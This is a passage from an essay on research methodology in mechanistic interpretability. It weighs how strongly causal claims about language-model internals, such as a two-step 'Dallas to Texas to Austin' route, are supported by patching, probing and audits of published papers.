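That seems wrong for this particular question, because the weights and the prompt determine every activation. There are no unrecorded circumstances to infer, and running the remaining layers gives the new outcome exactly. The network itself is the model that Joshi and colleagues say is missing. If a program picks the next word at random from the network's probabilities, the researcher also has to save the random seed or compare the probabilities instead of the words. Single-case claims about specified numbers are therefore among the easiest causal claims to check in a network, and the average effect is the mean of many single-case effects. Joshi and colleagues may not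 entirely disagree, since one of their open questions is when patching a transformer coincides with counterfactual reasoning.

The objection has limits, though, because rerunning the network answers questions about particular numbers, and "What if Haiku hadn't represented Texas?" doesn't specify any. We could set the Texas features to zero, to their average, to a negative multiple of their original values, or to their values on the Oakland prompt. We could then let the later layers recompute or hold some of them fixed. Each combination gives an exact answer to a slightly different question.

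A single-case result can also be a poor guide to how much a part contributed. Suppose the model says "Austin" whenever a score is above zero. The Texas route adds 4, the shortcut adds 3 and everything else subtracts 2, so the score is 5. Without the Texas route the score is 1, and without the shortcut it is 2, so the model says "Austin" either way. It is then true that the model would have said "Austin" without its Texas features, even though those features contributed the most to the score.

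Finally, Joshi and colleagues are right that an exact result for one prompt does not by itself establish anything about any other prompt. Most readers want to know about more than one prompt.

### How often the wording goes further than the experiment

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers claim too much. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers dated 2021 to 2026. For each claim, they coded the level the method could reach and the level the wording suggested, and recorded a gap when the second was higher.

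Among the methods, probing counted as association, and ablation and patching counted as intervention. Among the wordings, "correlates with" and "predicts" counted as association, and "mediates" and "causally affects" as intervention. The top level included "encodes", "represents", "computes", "performs", "stores" and "the circuit".

Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap between the claim and its evidence. For 76 of these the gap was one level, typically because the evidence came from activation patching but the claim described what the circuit "performs". For the other 23 it was two levels, as when a successful probe was reported as "the model encodes X". The gap rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. Papers on circuits had an average gap rate of 64%, compared with 35% for papers on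 practical applications.

In the Dallas study, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that Haiku "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally". Under the same coding, "performs" is a top-level verb and a feature swap is an intervention, so the claim is one level above the evidence. They add in the same sentence that shortcut reasoning exists alongside, but this wouldn't change the score, because qualifications don't count in the coding, and "may encode" is scored the same as "encodes".

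The exact percentage deserves little weight, for several reasons. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and coded the claims under human supervision. When seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, coded the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5 this time found gaps in 42%. Agreement about the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. When they excluded gaps that came only from "the" or from conventional verbs, the main figure fell to 47%.

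The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", its most important verb. The coding rules put "encodes" at the top level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. By the checklist, someone who writes that a model encodes what a probe can read has no gap between claim and evidence. This lends some support to their complaint that researchers have no shared vocabulary, but it also means that part of the 53.5% depends on a definition they don't always use.

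The top level also mixes different kinds of claim. "Encodes" is about what an activation means, and "the circuit" suggests there is only one circuit. Neither claim is about a single run, so someone could verify what would have happened in each of a thousand runs without establishing either. A gap in this audit is best read as a sign that a reader could take the sentence to mean more than the experiment showed. Joshi and colleagues say much the same and ask people not to cite the figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

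### Assumptions that the result depends on

Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also shortened to *Position*, examine the assumptions behind causal claims. Under the slogan "Validation is not identification", they distinguish a validation metric, which measures what changed after an intervention, from an *identification assumption*, which must hold for that change to support the claimed mechanism.

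They list three assumptions for patching: the parts under test must include all the routes that matter, patching must not activate a dormant route, and the score must capture the behaviour of interest. The second assumption was false for the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP, even though the validation result was good.

Using sparse autoencoders to explain a network requires assuming that their features are the network's own units, rather than one of many possible ways of dividing up its activations. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Lin and Liu complain that the earlier papers never stated the assumption, so readers couldn't tell which conclusions would change if it failed.

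They then audited ten deliberately chosen, well-known papers, so the results aren't estimates for the whole field. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed such assumptions in part. None tested whether an assumption was false, but three did some analysis of what would happen if it were. Five used a validation metric as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept them clearly apart.

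In a second audit, two coders found this substitution in 19 of 30 papers under a strict rule and in 26 under a permissive one. It was most common in work on sparse autoencoders (six of six papers under the strict rule) and least common in work on activation patching (two of seven), where Lin and Liu think published warnings about illusions have helped.

They also report that none of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, and treat this as their most robust finding. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area, so they could hardly have found such a section. Only the ten-paper audit, in which a single coder searched the main texts, is evidence on this point. The coders also agreed little better than chance about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

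The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want authors who make a causal claim to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to support a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse what happens if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
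5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

They borrow the idea from economics, where such statements haven't ended disputes about causes but have given people something definite to argue about.

The rule is limited because authors can only list the assumptions they have thought of, as Lin and Liu's own example shows. They criticise Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John, for never addressing dormant routes. But by Lin and Liu's own account, Makelov and colleagues raised that problem a year later. A numbered list would still have helped, because later critics could have said exactly which assumption had failed and which conclusions depended on it.

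Authors could also get around the rule, which applies only to causal claims, by writing "is associated with" and leaving readers to draw the causal conclusion themselves. Or they could copy the same paragraph of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers should learn to recognise boilerplate, which is rather optimistic. The fourth requirement is a better defence, because a stock paragraph is unlikely to describe a result that would refute the paper's specific claim.

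### Attention heads that passed three tests and failed a fourth

Authors often combine several kinds of evidence to make a claim safer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether this is enough to assign a role to an attention head. He used three open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with seven to eight billion parameters, and simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

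His clearest case is a group of five heads that Qwen needs for adding and subtracting clock times:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Necessity: remove the five heads | The right answer's log-probability fell by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question |
| Decodability: read the task from the activations | A simple classifier could identify the kind of question |
| Repair: restore the leading head's activity in the same prompt | Restoring it at the prompt's tokens undid 82% of the damage, and at the answer's tokens 6% |
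| Transfer: copy that head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 |

A drop of 1.875 means that the probability fell to less than a sixth of its value, so the heads clearly matter. In the transfer experiment, the copied activity carried something about the source prompt in general, not the instruction to add, as the transfer result alone might suggest. Quirke ran a control in which both prompts asked for the same operation, and the log-probability of the source prompt's answer still rose by 1.338. This is perhaps not very surprising, because the head is in Qwen's first layer and receives only the input tokens.

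None of the other heads he tested this way passed the transfer test either. In some, the copied activity had almost no effect, in some it moved the answer in the wrong direction, and in others the controls moved the answer as much as the copied activity did.

A failed transfer is evidence that these heads have no portable role only if the method would have detected a successful one. Quirke tested this with an internal state that other researchers had shown to be reusable. Adding this state raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. A similar method did override the instruction in a tiny network that he trained himself, but in only one of three training runs, and the state wasn't in an attention head. He therefore can't say whether the heads lack a portable state or his method misses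 it.

The study's full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type, and many results have no error bars. But the clock-time heads are a good counterexample, and one is enough to show that necessity, decodability and repair together don't imply transfer. Someone who had stopped after the third test could easily have written that these heads "select the operation".

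### The Dallas sentence at each level

The Dallas study did include a kind of transfer, since the team used California features from another prompt and the model output "Sacramento". The table gives a version of the claim for each level and what an author would need to state it.

| | Association | Intervention | Single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | When Haiku names a state's capital, features for that state tend to be active beforehand | Replacing one state's features with another's makes Haiku more likely to name the second state's capital | On the Dallas prompt, Haiku would have answered "Sacramento" if we had replaced its Texas features with California features at these strengths |
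| Evidence needed | Activations and answers on a list of prompts chosen in advance | The swap on many such prompts, with control swaps of the same size | One rerun of the prompt with exactly this change |
| Inputs covered | Prompts like those on the list | Prompts like those on the list | This prompt |
| Rivals not excluded | The features have no effect, and Haiku goes straight from city to capital | The swap works by a route that Haiku doesn't normally use, or the shortcut does most of the work in ordinary runs | The same two, and the possibility that this prompt is unusual |
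| Result that would refute it | On new prompts, the state's features are no more active when Haiku names its capital than when it names another | The swap does no more than the control swaps | The rerun gives another answer |

Lindsey and colleagues established the single-case claim most directly, because they made exactly this change. The claim about an average effect is logically weaker, which would usually make it easier to support, but it takes more work here because someone has to choose a fair list of prompts and run the swap on all of them.

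The original sentence goes further than any column, because "two-step reasoning" describes how Haiku normally gets its answer. Supporting it would require showing how much the Texas route contributes when nobody intervenes, and that the California features carry the state and not just the answer "Sacramento". A control like Quirke's could test the second point by putting the same features into a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If Haiku says "Los Angeles", the features carry the state, but if it says "Sacramento", they carry the answer, which would count against the two-step account.

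With these limits, a fair replacement for the sentence is: "On this prompt and several like it, Haiku represents the state internally, and changing that representation changes which capital Haiku names. A more direct route from the city to the capital also contributes, by an amount we didn't measure." This narrower claim still rules out the idea that Haiku only memorised a link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

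A success on the Dallas prompt also doesn't show that a model can combine any two facts it knows. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) describe earlier evidence on whether models can answer two-step questions without writing out the steps as mixed and inconclusive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that Claude Opus 4 got only 17% of a set of two-step questions right without written reasoning, and 31% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Newer models do better on such questions.

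### The case against so much caution

Some experienced researchers think demands like these put effort in the wrong place. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an Anthropic note from March 2024, argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on numbers. They describe papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very carefully. Error bars on such a metric don't show whether it tracks the property. When their own team tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders, the summary statistics looked promising, and the team found they were misleading only after people read the features.

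The objection applies to the audits too. The figure "53.5% of claims" measures verbs precisely, but it is unclear how closely verbs match what readers come to believe. Joshi and colleagues could find out by asking readers what they think each sentence means.

Olah and Jermyn also point out that a test between hypotheses is only useful if the right one is among them. A physicist in the 1800s listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics. If a field doesn't yet know the candidate explanations, asking every paper to name rival explanations may just produce lists of the wrong ones.

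One proposed alternative to statistical significance is the *signal of structure*, the idea that some observations are too complex and orderly to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Robert Hooke didn't need a control group when he saw cells through his microscope, and it wouldn't have mattered if he had looked at hundreds of dull things first and reported only the cells.

This argument works well for claims that something exists. If the graph for one prompt shows a Texas step and the swap confirms it, the step exists in that run, however many other prompts the team discarded. But selection matters if the claim is that the model "usually" works this way, and claims about function need more evidence too, since Hooke couldn't tell from his picture what cells do. The pattern also has to come from the thing being studied, and random directions in BERT gave readable patterns too. Olah and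 Jermyn anticipate this problem, citing methods that highlight parts of an image but mostly reproduce the image's own structure. They also say that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. So they aren't really defending untested claims, and sometimes the signal of structure itself needs a baseline test.

Stories are useful early on, before anyone knows what to measure. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs generate hypotheses, which they then test by intervening. The story "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" has Texas as the middle step, which suggests keeping the prompt the same and changing the model's representation of Texas. A table of thousands of correlations contains that suggestion too, but few people would notice it.

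A hypothesis about part of a network can become that part's name before anyone has tested it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant denied that induction heads exist, if the name means that induction accounts for most of what such a head does. The participants estimated that replacing such a head with code that does only induction would recover about 10 to 20% of what the head contributes. They had the same argument about a "French neuron", which is active on French text but might be doing something much more specific there. A defender of the names replied that he had never meant that these parts do nothing else, and that finding any such structure was already informative. Both sides seem right, and the phrase "a head that sometimes does induction" would have avoided the dispute.

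Disclosure also takes time. A researcher who notices 50 odd things in a week can't run controls for all of them, and if each one needed a numbered list of assumptions, most would never appear in print. It seems reasonable to ask for more controls and disclosure as the claim gets stronger. "We noticed that this feature is active on legal text about Texas" needs almost none, while "This feature is how the model identifies Texas" needs most of what Lin and Liu ask for. Joshi and colleagues likewise say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work.

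### Correcting claims after publication

Even careful authors will miss some assumptions and rival explanations that others find later. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), including Quirke, think that ordinary peer review handles these later findings badly. Failed replications, small corrections and negative results often aren't enough for a paper, so they end up in blog comments, Discord servers and private messages, where newcomers won't find them.

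They propose a public platform where anyone can attach such results to a published claim at any time. Researchers would debate guidelines there and keep revising them, somewhat like Wikipedia pages. The platform would also record what each claim depends on, down to the experiment or plot. If an assumption proved false, every claim that relied on it would get a warning. For example, a warning about dormant routes could have appeared on every paper that relies on patching along a single direction, instead of reaching only the people who had read Makelov and colleagues.

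Their opening example is the dispute about permutation networks. A platform might have made the contradiction visible sooner, but resolving it took a new piece of mathematics, which collecting comments can't replace.

To answer the usual objection that standards stifle new ideas, Lan and colleagues ask only for minimal guidelines, which people can remove if nobody can justify them. They also say that passing a checklist shouldn't count as proof of quality. Getting people to take part is a bigger problem, because checking other people's work earns little credit. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews would change this, but they admit that the platform has no users yet. For now, the easiest part of the proposal to adopt is the record of dependencies, since any author can state in a paper which experiment supports which sentence.

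### Where a story belongs in a paper

A story can be useful and honest in an introduction if it is presented as a guess alongside a rival explanation. Readers can see what the experiment is for from a sentence like "Haiku might go through Texas, or it might link Dallas directly to Austin." Ideally, researchers preregister the guess along with a prediction.

Overstatement is worse in the abstract, because many people read nothing else. The abstract should state the claim only as strongly as the evidence supports and say which inputs it covers. If there is room for only one sentence about Dallas, it should describe the swap rather than reasoning.

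After the results, the story can return as an interpretation, provided that readers can see which parts of it someone has tested. In a diagram, the authors could draw solid arrows for the links they confirmed by intervening and dashed arrows for those that only the graph supports. Prose needs something similar. A marked version of the Dallas story might read:

> We think Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin partly by way of Texas. When we replaced the Texas features with California features to test the step from state to capital, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin, and we have not measured how much each route contributes. We do not know how Haiku retrieves the capital once it has the state. We would give up this explanation if the same California features produced "Sacramento" when the question was about the largest city.
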